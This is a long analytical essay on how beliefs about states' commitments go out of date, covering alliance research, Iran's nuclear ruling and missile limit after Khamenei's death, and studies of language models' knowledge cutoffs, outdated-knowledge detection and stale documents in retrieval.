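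The treaties had also become vaguer. Most American defence treaties of the period commit each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States sent Taiwan air-to-air missiles and heavy artillery and escorted its supply boats. The dataset records a violation because it counts a state as taking part in a war only if it suffers at least 100 deaths or contributes at least 1,000 troops. Storm finds five cases in which a war tested an American promise between 1945 and 2003, all coded as broken. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, both of which the United States had promised to defend.

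An advisory system that gave 14 per cent as the chance of the United States defending an ally would therefore be badly misusing the number. These rates also don't measure revision risk. They measure the share of promises that held once war had tested them, and they mix promises that had expired with promises that nobody ever meant to keep. They leave out alliances that governments abrogate or renegotiate in peacetime before the scheduled end date, which *Premature Alliance Termination* examines.

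### New leaders and new supporters

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds again put compliance at about 75 per cent and examined what distinguished the broken promises. States were more likely to break an alliance if their power or domestic political institutions had changed since they signed it. Non-democracies and major powers also broke their promises more often. Continuing to trust a promise after a change in power or institutions fits the definition of a stale belief well, because many of the promises were probably sincere when governments made them.

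In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) examined how changes of leader affected alliances, UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade, covering countries with more than 500,000 people between 1919 and 2018. The most important factor was whether the new leader depended on different groups at home from the previous one. Presidents tend to continue their predecessor's policies if they inherit the same party and voters, and are more likely to change them if they come to power with a different coalition. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, an earlier article by Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), tested the same idea on UN votes alone.

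The effect was generally weaker in democracies. Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, gives two reasons. Democratic leaders need so many supporters that the coalitions of successive leaders usually overlap, and legislatures, courts and officials can slow down a leader who does want change. For example, President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines announced that he would move away from the United States and towards China, but this largely did not happen, partly because the US alliance was so ingrained in the bureaucracy. Trade policy was an exception, as democracies changed it as readily as other states did. For sanctions, the pattern appeared only when the researchers left out the United States, which rarely changes its sanctions whoever is president.

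Most of this evidence concerns cooperation, but *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* used data on leaders' coalitions to study adversaries. When a rival's leader came to depend on different supporters, the rivalry became much more likely to end. So a system that treats every change of government as a new danger would miss cases where it wrongly believes the rival is still hostile.

A new leader does not always change a country's behaviour. In *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, Mehrl (2025) expected countries with new leaders to order fewer weapons from their existing suppliers, but found no consistent effect in data from 1950 to 2022, even when the ruling coalition changed or the country was a highly personalised dictatorship. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, Russia and China kept supplying arms, although several smaller suppliers seem to have stopped. Relationships that serve both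 governments may survive a change of leader more easily than a promise that rests on one person's judgement.

Outsiders know less about a new leader, even when policy continues. Mehrl describes research on crisis bargaining in which a new leader's resolve is private information and opponents apply pressure to gauge it. An old entry about how a state reacts to pressure might still be correct under its new leader, but it is based on how a predecessor behaved.

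Policies can also change under the same leader. Two months after Olaf Scholz became Germany's chancellor, Russia invaded Ukraine, and he promised in a speech to send weapons and raise defence spending to 2 per cent of national income. Mattes said in 2023 that the weapons had been slow to arrive in quantity and that the government had already retreated from spending 2 per cent every year. A system that completely revised its view of German policy on the day of the speech would have overestimated the change.

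### How commitments end

The simplest case is the death or removal of the person who made the promise. This is easy to notice and has a definite date, but the studies of leadership suggest it is only a reason to recheck the promise, since many successors keep their predecessors' policies.

Some commitments end when a government replaces the document that contains them, as Russia did with its published nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The old wording then has a clear end date, but the new wording may change little about what the state would do.

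A commitment can also stop applying because of its own terms. American obligations under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization covered only communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige the United States to help Pakistan when India attacked it in 1971, though a separate agreement with Pakistan arguably did. Anyone who had stored the commitment as "the United States will defend Pakistan" would have lost the condition. Sometimes the condition is unwritten, and outsiders can only guess at it from the government's apparent reasons.

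In other cases a state acts against what it promised. The Soviet Union had a defence pact with Hungary when it invaded the country in 1956. Conduct is strong evidence of a state's intentions, but one act may be an exception, a local commander's decision or a bluff.

The end of a promise is hardest to detect when leaders simply stop repeating it. No event marks the date, and a busy government may also fail to repeat a promise it still intends to keep. This is particularly difficult for a system that searches for documents, because there is no new statement to find and the search will keep returning the old ones.

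### Iran's ruling against nuclear weapons

The religious ruling, or fatwa, that Ali Khamenei issued against nuclear weapons could have ended in several of these ways at once. Nasrawi (2026), in *By killing Khamenei, the US/Israel killed his ban on nukes*, traces it to the mid-1990s and says it was announced publicly in October 2003 and stated officially to the International Atomic Energy Agency in August 2005. But a commentary in The National points out that Iran never published a clear text. Khamenei's website only summarised his view that building and using such weapons was a sin. Isfahani, the opposition researcher, argues that the ruling banned only the use of nuclear weapons and that officials falsely presented it as a ban on the bomb itself. The content of the commitment was therefore in doubt even before its expiry became a question.

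On 26 February 2026, President Masoud Pezeshkian reaffirmed Iran's pledge not to have a nuclear weapon. He said that Khamenei's announcement of the pledge settled the matter because a religious leader, unlike a politician, cannot lie. A system could have recorded that date as the last confirmation of the official position, but it should also have noted that the president rested the pledge entirely on Khamenei's word.

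Two days later American and Israeli forces killed Khamenei. From 28 February, a careful system could have reported only that Iran's declared policy had been against nuclear weapons, that Khamenei, who issued the ruling against them, was dead, and that nobody with authority had yet confirmed or withdrawn it.

Commentators soon disagreed about what his death meant for the ruling. Nasrawi argued on 3 March that it had died with him, because Shia Muslims are generally supposed to follow a living scholar, but acknowledged that many believe they may keep following a dead one. The National's commentary of 12 March argued that a ruling outlives its author but depends on his successors for its authority. Trita Parsi, of the Quincy Institute in Washington, told CNN that "the nuclear fatwa is dead" (Salem and Gharagozlou, *Cornered and wounded, will Iran now go for a nuclear bomb?*). His reason was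 that opinion in Iran had shifted after two bombing campaigns that began during negotiations. Sina Azodi, who has written a book on Iran's nuclear policy, added that Iran had held back partly for fear of American and Israeli attack, and the attack had now come anyway. If he is right, the attack removed an unwritten reason for the policy.

A system that picked one of these answers in March would have been presenting an argument as a fact. It could safely have said that experts disagreed and that the decision now lay with Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father on 8 March. His first statement as leader, which a newsreader delivered on state television, did not mention the nuclear programme. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, told Al Jazeera that the policy "should not differ greatly" but that "we must wait until we become aware of his views". Araghchi was unusually honest that his belief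 had no current confirmation. A system could have stored his statement almost as he said it, but it would have been wrong to keep only the first half and log it as a reaffirmation.

By the summer there was more evidence about who held power. DW's *Iran after Khamenei* (2026) reported on 9 July that the new leader had still not appeared in public and that the war had made the Revolutionary Guards more confident. At his father's mourning ceremonies, official images focused on Guards commanders, while Iran's three living former presidents did not appear with the other leading figures. By the reasoning of Leeds and Mattes, this could matter more than the family continuity, because a son who depends mainly on the Guards might have a different coalition from his father's. It is hard to say whether this was a real change, because Reza Talebi, an analyst quoted by DW, thinks the power of senior clerics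 had been shrinking throughout Ali Khamenei's 37 years in office.

The argument became more open in the autumn. Isfahani reports that on 30 October Mohammad Javad Haj-Aliakbari, who chairs the council that nominates Iran's Friday prayer leaders, called a revision of nuclear doctrine "a national demand". Reports also suggested that Mojtaba Khamenei might revoke the ruling. On 2 November, Prensa Latina's *Iran rules out new decisions to change nuclear doctrine* (2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had responded that Iran had taken no new decision. The headline overstates his words, because he did not rule out a future decision. A system could have stated on that date that a senior official denied any change, that influential clerics wanted one, and that the denial was not a new promise.

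On 22 November Mohammad Jafar Asadi, the deputy head of Iran's central military headquarters, said that religious rulings on building a nuclear bomb could change with circumstances. *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (Goldberg, 2026) carried the headline that a general "questions Khamenei's fatwa". The Egyptian news site Vetogate gave a fuller and milder account in *مسؤول عسكري إيراني يلمح إلى إمكانية تغيُّر فتوى صناعة السلاح النووي* (2026). Asadi said that he was not a religious jurist and had no authority to issue a ruling, and that jurists often differ. Euronews' *من التحريم إلى احتمال التصنيع* (2026) noted on the same day that Araghchi had described the official position as unchanged, while allowing that both sides had arguments.

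Asadi's remark is weak evidence of a decision. In 2024, while Ali Khamenei was alive, the commander responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites went further, calling a reversal of doctrine "likely and conceivable", and no public reversal followed. A system that lacked the 2024 statement might have treated Asadi's remark as a break with the past. On 22 November, a system could have said that the declared policy still stood, that officials were publicly discussing its end, and that the last confirmation of the policy to cite the ruling's author as a living authority was almost nine months old.

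### The limit on missile range

Ali Khamenei had also set Iran's 2,000-kilometre limit on missile range, so his death put both commitments in doubt on the same day. After 28 February, a system should have listed the range limit as unconfirmed, despite Araghchi's later assurance. By 23 March, once Israel and Britain had both confirmed the launch towards Diego Garcia, it could have reported that Iranian forces had fired well beyond the limit, but not that Iran had abandoned the limit as a policy. Tehran denied the launch even though its own state media had reported it, and Isfahani describes it as a desperate wartime act by commanders standing in for an absent leader.

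The claim that the policy has ended rests largely on an opinion article in which Isfahani interprets the "no geographical limit" directive of 31 October. A poster published with the directive shows those words on the nose of a missile. Isfahani considers whether Iran is bluffing or hopes to trade the directive away in negotiations, and concludes that it is more likely announcing a real change in stages. That may be correct, but the same evidence fits the other two explanations reasonably well.

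A system could therefore have stated in November that planners should no longer rely on the limit, and that Iran had not formally announced its end. The first statement matters more to the British official asking about Diego Garcia. The leader who set the missile limit also issued the nuclear ruling, yet in late November, after his death, officials were still describing the nuclear policy as unchanged. A rule that deleted every commitment when its author died would have correctly removed the missile limit but removed the nuclear ruling too early.

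### Allies' promises and one's own

Advisory systems also contain beliefs about friendly governments, and these go out of date in the same ways. In August 2026 the Pentagon was planning to revise its nuclear employment guidance, the instructions American forces follow when planning for the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the revision would emphasize tactical weapons and limited strikes more. It might also give less weight to "damage limitation", the requirement that American forces be able to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear weapons.

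Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 5 August that he wanted options proportionate to American interests in regional crises, which he called "non-existential" in specific cases. Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, said the aim was to make adversaries less willing to consider using such weapons themselves. The part about damage limitation came from NBC News, and neither man discussed strategic forces at length in public. A senior congressional staffer told NBC that the study contradicted the president's position.

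If a Japanese or South Korean official had asked a system that month how Washington would respond to a limited nuclear attack, the official would have needed to know that the existing guidance was under review. The system would have been wrong to describe the new approach as American policy, because the Pentagon had not finished the revision and opponents in Congress might still change it. Neither a death nor an election prompted the revision. Mattes's finding that democracies keep steadier policies is some reassurance for allies, though she also warned that growing polarisation could weaken the pattern.

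American planners have a similar problem. If they use software to estimate how China would react in a crisis, the answer depends partly on what Chinese leaders think the United States would do. Colby gave his speech in public, so those leaders may have revised their view of American intentions in August, before the Pentagon had changed any of its guidance.

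## Does a language model know how old its knowledge is?

A language model's published training cutoff is the nearest equivalent to the completion date of an intelligence assessment, but tests on dozens of models have shown that their knowledge often isn't complete up to that date. A model with a published cutoff of January 2025 may therefore lack information about earlier changes in Iranian doctrine or American alliance policy. The tests also showed that asking a model for its own cutoff can give an even less accurate answer.

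### Old copies of the web

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the source version that best matches what a model learned. They worked mainly with Wikipedia, because its articles change constantly and every old version survives. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a low value suggests that the model trained on that text or something very close to it. The month with the lowest average perplexity was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

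A model's knowledge was sometimes several years older than its newest training data. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted articles as they stood in mid-2019. Researchers who searched the data found that more than 80 per cent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

This happens partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that gathers pages from across the web in repeated sweeps. A sweep in 2023 will pick up a site that copied a Wikipedia article in 2017 and never updated the copy. The developers of one Falcon model left out every page hosted by Wikipedia, but the model still best predicted versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020, because other sites carried copies.

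Developers also try to remove duplicates, which can push the effective cutoff back in two ways. The software often misses copies that differ only in their spacing or footnote numbers, so several old versions of an article may survive alongside the current one. When the software does catch duplicates, it can remove copies that were keeping the model up to date. The developers of the Pile, a training dataset, deliberately included the March 2020 edition of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on the Pile matched that month closely. Models trained on a version without the duplicates matched an earlier date, because old copies from the web then had more influence.

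For New York Times articles, however, the same method found effective cutoffs close to the stated ones in the older models that the researchers could test. A newspaper publishes an article once, but people keep copying and quoting old versions of texts that have since changed, such as Wikipedia pages. A state's doctrine is more like a Wikipedia page in this respect. Even a model trained after the launch towards Diego Garcia would probably have been trained on far more text describing Khamenei's missile cap as current than text describing its end, though nobody has measured effective cutoffs for doctrines.

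Outsiders can rarely check any of this for the models that governments buy, because the developers keep their training data secret. Olmo, a model made by the institute Ai2, has public training data. Ai2's account of the research, *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), quotes Marc Marone, one of the researchers, as saying that they applied the same methods to some closed models but "can't verify our findings like we could for Olmo".

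### The thin months before the cutoff

Perplexity is hard to measure on a closed model, because the developer may not reveal the probabilities behind the model's answers. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking models about the news. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human judges. The researchers then used a statistical method to look for dates at which a model's scores suddenly dropped.

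| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
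| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023 and 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, when its score fell almost to zero. It declined to answer nearly half the questions about the second period. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 was accurate as an outer limit, but its knowledge of the almost two years before the drop was patchier. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was worse for a user relying on the stated date. Its score dropped about ten months before its stated cutoff, but it attempted roughly two-thirds of the questions about later events and got most of them wrong.

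Training data often has little about the months just before it ends, because people go on writing about an event for years. A crawl soon after a change of doctrine collects the announcement and some early commentary, but not the books, papers and encyclopaedia entries that will eventually describe it. For example, Russia replaced its published nuclear doctrine in November 2024. A model whose training data ended two months later could have learned the new wording, but that data would also have included several years of analysis of the old doctrine.

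Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the intermediate drops mark separate stages of training. That may be right for some models, but their results show a drop in February 2023 for thirteen models from nine companies, and so many companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training in the same month. A change in web data that they all used, or a run of harder questions, seems a better explanation. Nor do scores always decline before the cutoff, since Grok-4 scored about 1.7 on events up to late 2024.

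These dates are also of limited use to an official because about half the questions came from two British news outlets, the Independent and the Daily Mail, and many concern celebrities, sport or crime. A model could answer them well and still know little about a change in Chinese nuclear policy that only specialists discussed. The published results cover models released up to August 2025, and newer models may have smaller gaps.

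Old knowledge can also affect an answer when the user hasn't asked about anything recent. In one trial, researchers indirectly asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, but the model applied older, looser American limits and didn't mention that its information might be out of date. An old assumption about an enemy could enter a comparison of military plans in the same way.

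### What year does the model think it is?

A model could compensate for old knowledge if it kept track of how much time had passed. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) tested for this in two ways. The researchers asked for the current year in ten wordings. They also gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and checked whether it was more likely to continue with "was" or "were", or with "is", "are" or "will". They repeated this for other years, and the first year for which the past tense was less likely than the present or future was taken as the year implied by the model's grammar.

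The grammatical year was a good guide to when the main stage of training ended, with an average error of about ten months across 13 models. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues missed by 2.7 years on the same models, partly because it measures the age of one source and not the end of training. Neither of the new study's two attempts to infer the current year from the models' factual knowledge gave a clear date. This is to be expected if knowledge of different subjects ends at different times.

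The year a model states comes from a later stage of training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions. Before this stage, a small version of Olmo gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years depending on the wording. Afterwards it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers moved all the years in the instruction data forward by 200, the stated year also moved forward by 200.

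Developers often give a model today's date in a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's question. When the researchers trained a small Olmo model to use such prompts, a new date changed its stated year to the right one for 94.6 per cent of 351 target years, but its grammatical year for only 1.7 per cent. Retraining on altered dates and directly editing the model's settings did no better at moving both years together across the whole range.

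The failure is less severe than these percentages suggest, because the target years ran from 1900 to 2250. A real advisory system has to account for a gap of only a year or two, and when the target was 2029, the stated year and the grammatical year both matched it. Larger models sometimes did better. The biggest Qwen model tested stated the right year every time and got the grammatical year right for 53 per cent of targets. The study didn't examine whether a model with the wrong grammatical year gives worse advice, but it shows that a correct date at the top of an answer is weak evidence that the model has adjusted the rest of its knowledge to that date.

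### The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Hours later, Wired magazine asked the free default versions of several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and added that the confusion might come from sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Another chatbot first replied that it had no such information, then searched the web and answered correctly. Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, written the same day, reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not get the news wrong.

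The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its training data would have contained years of text about President Maduro and nothing about his capture. The lack of any report would have been strong evidence against a claim that he had been captured before the cutoff, but it was no evidence against a capture sixteen months later. A model that doesn't allow for the time since its cutoff will treat both cases the same way. Developers also train chatbots to correct users' false assumptions, and a question about a captured president may look like the rumours and hoaxes that chatbots are supposed to reject.

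Perplexity's answer included the date of its information, late 2025, which should have prevented the mistake. That was the last-confirmed date for the belief that Maduro was in office, yet the system used the old confirmation to dismiss a report of a later event.

Both services could search the web, but chatbots don't search for every question because searching takes computing power and slows the reply. Software triggers a search based on the question's wording and context, and companies don't disclose exactly how. It may skip the search when the model's training isn't enough. A system that doesn't detect that its knowledge is old is less likely to look for the newer information that would reveal this. Israel's military intelligence left its listening devices mostly off in 1973 for a similar reason. In Perplexity's case, a spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as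 "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that it spent fewer resources on the answer.

CJR argues that the cutoff was not the real cause. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Marcus puts more blame on the models, which he says lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise. He found the problem apparently fixed within hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. If so, the 5 January test is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would handle the next unexpected event. The two explanations are compatible, since the denial required both old training and a failure to search.

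Even after searching, models did not always confirm the capture. In another small test, Republic World (2026) found that ChatGPT drew on news reports of it but treated them as speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the event.

A few questions to free chatbots on one morning can't support Marcus's conclusion that using language models to plot strategy in a war is "laughable", because a paid or government system may search more readily and draw on better sources. They do support a narrower concern. Anyone who doubted ChatGPT on 3 January could turn on the news, but an official asking about a secret change in a rival's plans might have no way to check the answer.

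### A sign of change inside the model

One remedy would be to detect which answers are likely to be out of date and check only those. The Maduro replies show why checking only low-confidence answers can fail. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for a better sign of outdated knowledge in the calculations a model performs before it answers (*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*).

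The researchers began with 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database that records when people and organisations held positions. They wrote 3,511 questions from these facts, each about a specific year, such as "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" Regardless of the model's answer, they labelled a fact as changed if the office-holder at the model's training cutoff differed from the one in Wikidata on 27 April 2026. The same fact could count as changed for an older model and unchanged for a newer one.

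They then sorted the answers into five main categories by combining this label with the name the model gave. The examples come from Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022.

| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | Model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who left before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020, when it was Sharp |
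| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had already left by the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when it was Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when it was Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name not in the recorded history | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026, when it was Jelavić |

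The Pennsylvania answer is the closest to an out-of-date belief about a rival, because it was right when training ended. The Paris answer was already wrong by then, and old copies of web pages could produce that kind of error. Some "confabulations" may be correct names missing from Wikidata, so the model didn't necessarily invent the answers in that category.

As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

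p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the set of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function that maps the total into that range. Training adjusts w and b until changed facts tend to receive high scores, and does not alter the language model. The researchers trained the probe on 80 per cent of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the model's cutoff, so that the probe could not guess the label from the year in the question.

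Each method was scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed fact than to a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Across six models, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93. Methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, so they were nearly useless for this purpose.

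Some of those methods measure entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Others repeat the question and check whether the answers agree. A model that has read "Governor Wolf" thousands of times will give his name confidently and consistently. Almost a third of the stale-recall answers were more certain than the typical correct answer.

The probe also detected something different from uncertainty. When the researchers removed from the hidden states the information that best predicted correctness or uncertainty, the probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.006. A separate probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, although one model supplied only 18 examples of stale recall. If that result held for other topics, it would help an adviser separate outdated beliefs from those that were never true.

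Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether their knowledge is likely to be out of date. A model cannot learn about an event that happened after its training data ended, so unless the stated cutoffs are too early, the signal must be closer to a forecast. By September 2022, for example, term limits barred Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, from running again and the campaign to replace him was under way, so text from the time would have shown that he would soon leave office. The study does not establish which parts of the training data produce the signal.

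To test whether the probe had merely learned which jobs change hands often, the researchers compared it with a volatility baseline, a formula that uses only how often a position changed before the cutoff and how long ago the cutoff was. They then simulated a user who could check one-fifth of a model's answers against Wikidata. Choosing answers with the probe caught 63 per cent of the changed facts, compared with 49 for the volatility baseline, 45 for entropy and 20 for random choice.

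The practical gain was smaller than one might expect from those figures. After the checks, 76.5 per cent of all answers were right with the probe, 73.0 per cent with entropy and 71.7 per cent with random choice. Many of the wrong answers were unrelated to change, because these small models had often never learned who held the office. The probe also left more than a third of the changed facts unchecked. The volatility baseline did fairly well for a formula that doesn't use the model's hidden states, which would matter to a government that cannot see them in its supplier's model.

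### From office-holders to intentions

Wikidata records when a governor left office, but no comparable list records when states changed their intentions. To train a probe on commitments, researchers would have to judge, for hundreds of past promises, whether each was still in force on two given dates. Outsiders could not settle this even for Khamenei's missile cap or his nuclear ruling. The alliance datasets are the nearest substitute, but they mostly cover promises between friendly states rather than rivals.

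A question about a state's intentions also has no single short answer. A governor's name is right or wrong, but a useful statement about Iran's response to the use of British bases would include conditions, exceptions and a degree of confidence. A broader version of the experiment covered 18 kinds of fact, and the probe averaged 0.82 on kinds it hadn't been trained on. This suggests that the signal isn't limited to governors and football coaches, although every answer in that version was a person, an organisation or a title.

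The probe's weakest results are the most relevant to long-standing commitments. About 8 per cent of the questions concerned positions that had never changed hands before the cutoff. On these, the probe caught 48 per cent of the changed facts, hardly better than the 44 per cent for entropy, and the volatility baseline was no better than chance. Many red lines have a similar history, appearing constant until they fail. The probe also did worse on facts that, like private intentions, rarely appear near a date in ordinary web text. Its AUROC fell from 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions to 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest.

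All six models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their cutoffs ran from September 2022 to June 2024. Nobody has published the same test on the much larger models that governments now use. The method also requires access to a model's hidden states, which an organisation has if it runs an open model on its own computers but not if it uses ChatGPT or Claude over the internet. NATO might be able to try it, since its version of Maven supports models from Mistral and Meta, and both companies have released open models.

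The probe could be useful sooner for a simpler task, deciding which leaders' names a system should verify before it discusses their commitments. The experiment covered facts about who holds an office, and a change of leader is a reason to recheck what the previous one promised. But Ali Khamenei had been supreme leader since 1989 and died in an airstrike, so neither past turnover nor a scheduled election would have given much warning. The simulation also replaced every answer that the probe selected for checking with the correct one from Wikidata, whereas an adviser on a rival's intentions would first have to find the newer evidence.

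## Does giving the system current documents solve the problem?

Retrieval is the usual way to give a model newer evidence, and it can work very well. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave six open models current statements of medical guidance, and the models corrected 97 to 100 per cent of the answers they had got wrong on their own. But a search can also return an old document, and models often follow it even when they would have answered correctly without it.

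### Where the dates get lost

Suppose that in early April 2026 a British official asks an advisory system whether Iran limits the range of its missiles. The system's collection holds years of statements about Khamenei's 2,000-kilometre cap, but only about two weeks of reports on the launch towards Diego Garcia. The software has to choose a handful of passages. Keyword search looks for words that the question and the document share. Dense search converts both into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. *TEMPS* (2026) points out that developers do not train the underlying models to distinguish between times, so dense search matches the subject and can miss the date. A 2021 article about the cap may match the official's question as well as one from last week.

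Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how often search returns outdated text. They wrote questions about facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, and built a mock search engine that held both old and current versions of the articles. The first five results included an outdated version for 88 per cent of questions and a current one for 87 per cent. When the engine ranked older documents lower, outdated versions appeared for 50 per cent of questions, but current ones also appeared less often, for 70 per cent. Old versions of a Wikipedia article closely resemble the current one, which may make them unusually hard to separate. But in the official's collection, the old statements also greatly outnumber the new ones.

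*TimelyRAG* (2026) compares several ways of making retrieval sensitive to time. Adding the date to the search lowered the scores of both search methods by about a quarter or more. Filtering documents by the correct dates raised the keyword search's score by more than half, but a working system would not have those dates.

A document may also be much newer than the claims in it. If a newspaper reprints an old interview, or a new article mentions the missile cap in a background paragraph, the claim gets a new publication date without any new evidence. Search software that favours recent documents will then favour the old claim. Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9 per cent of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. The true share is probably higher, because the sample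 left out many likely matches. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

Long documents often have to be shortened before the model can use them, and summaries tend to drop dates. In *The Sleeping Agent*, Kyrkewood (2026) had a small Claude model condense parts of ten long conversations. Only 3 per cent of the dates and other expressions of time survived word for word, but so did only 8 per cent of the names, so part of the loss reflects how short the summaries were. The effect on answers is better evidence. Another model working from the summaries answered 16 per cent of "when" questions correctly. After Kyrkewood added one sentence telling the summariser to keep dates and times, it answered 47 per cent correctly, and its other answers were no worse. The same sentence may not work as well on intelligence reports, but it is easy to try.

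Changing the tense can mislead in a similar way. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) explains that a finding in the past tense describes one sample, but in the present tense it seems to apply now. "Khamenei said in 2021 that he had capped the range" could become "Iran caps the range of its missiles", and the model that writes the final answer would have no indication that the evidence was five years old.

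### Several reports, one source

The official's system may also retrieve three reports of the cap that all go back to one interview. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) sets out how much each should count. If a report is right with probability r, an independent report that supports a claim adds this amount to the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true:

log(r / (1 − r))

An exact copy of a report already counted adds no evidence. In an invented example, a claim starts at even odds and each report is right 80 per cent of the time. Each independent report supporting the claim multiplies the odds by four, so three of them raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. One report and two copies of it raise the odds only to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

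Some models give a claim more weight when it is repeated, even if they are told that the reports are copies of one story. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models had nothing to go on except the reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of the claims after a single report and 71 per cent after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a Microsoft model, the figures were 21 and 90 per cent. Adding a note that all three reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model they tested, rejected every claim when identical copies came with the note. When the three reports were worded differently, it accepted every claim without the note and 36 per cent with it.

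*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging, since most of the models it covers gave exact repetitions much less weight. It also warns that three AI agents drawing on the same collection of documents may supply far less independent information than their three messages suggest. A shared source is still hard to recognise when the wording differs. When Metales and colleagues filtered out detected copies, phi4's acceptance of copied false claims fell from around 60 per cent to 9 per cent, with little loss of true ones. Yet their best test for reworded stories caught only 17 per cent of the real news reports that derived from the same source. If a cable, a briefing note and an annual assessment all relied on one agent, the test would probably miss the connection.

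### How an old document overturns a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals, cases where a change in official advice or rules made the old answer wrong. They took 87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from the policies of online platforms. One medical example is the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. In law, the US Supreme Court in 2024 ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. The old documents were genuine, so these cases resemble stale beliefs more closely than experiments with invented falsehoods do.

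The researchers first asked each question without any document. They then asked it again with a short dated statement of the old advice, and counted an answer as overturned only if the model had been right the first time and was not the second:

overturned rate = answers right alone but not with the old document / answers right alone

This leaves out questions the model would have got wrong anyway. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 92.5 per cent of a sample of 200.

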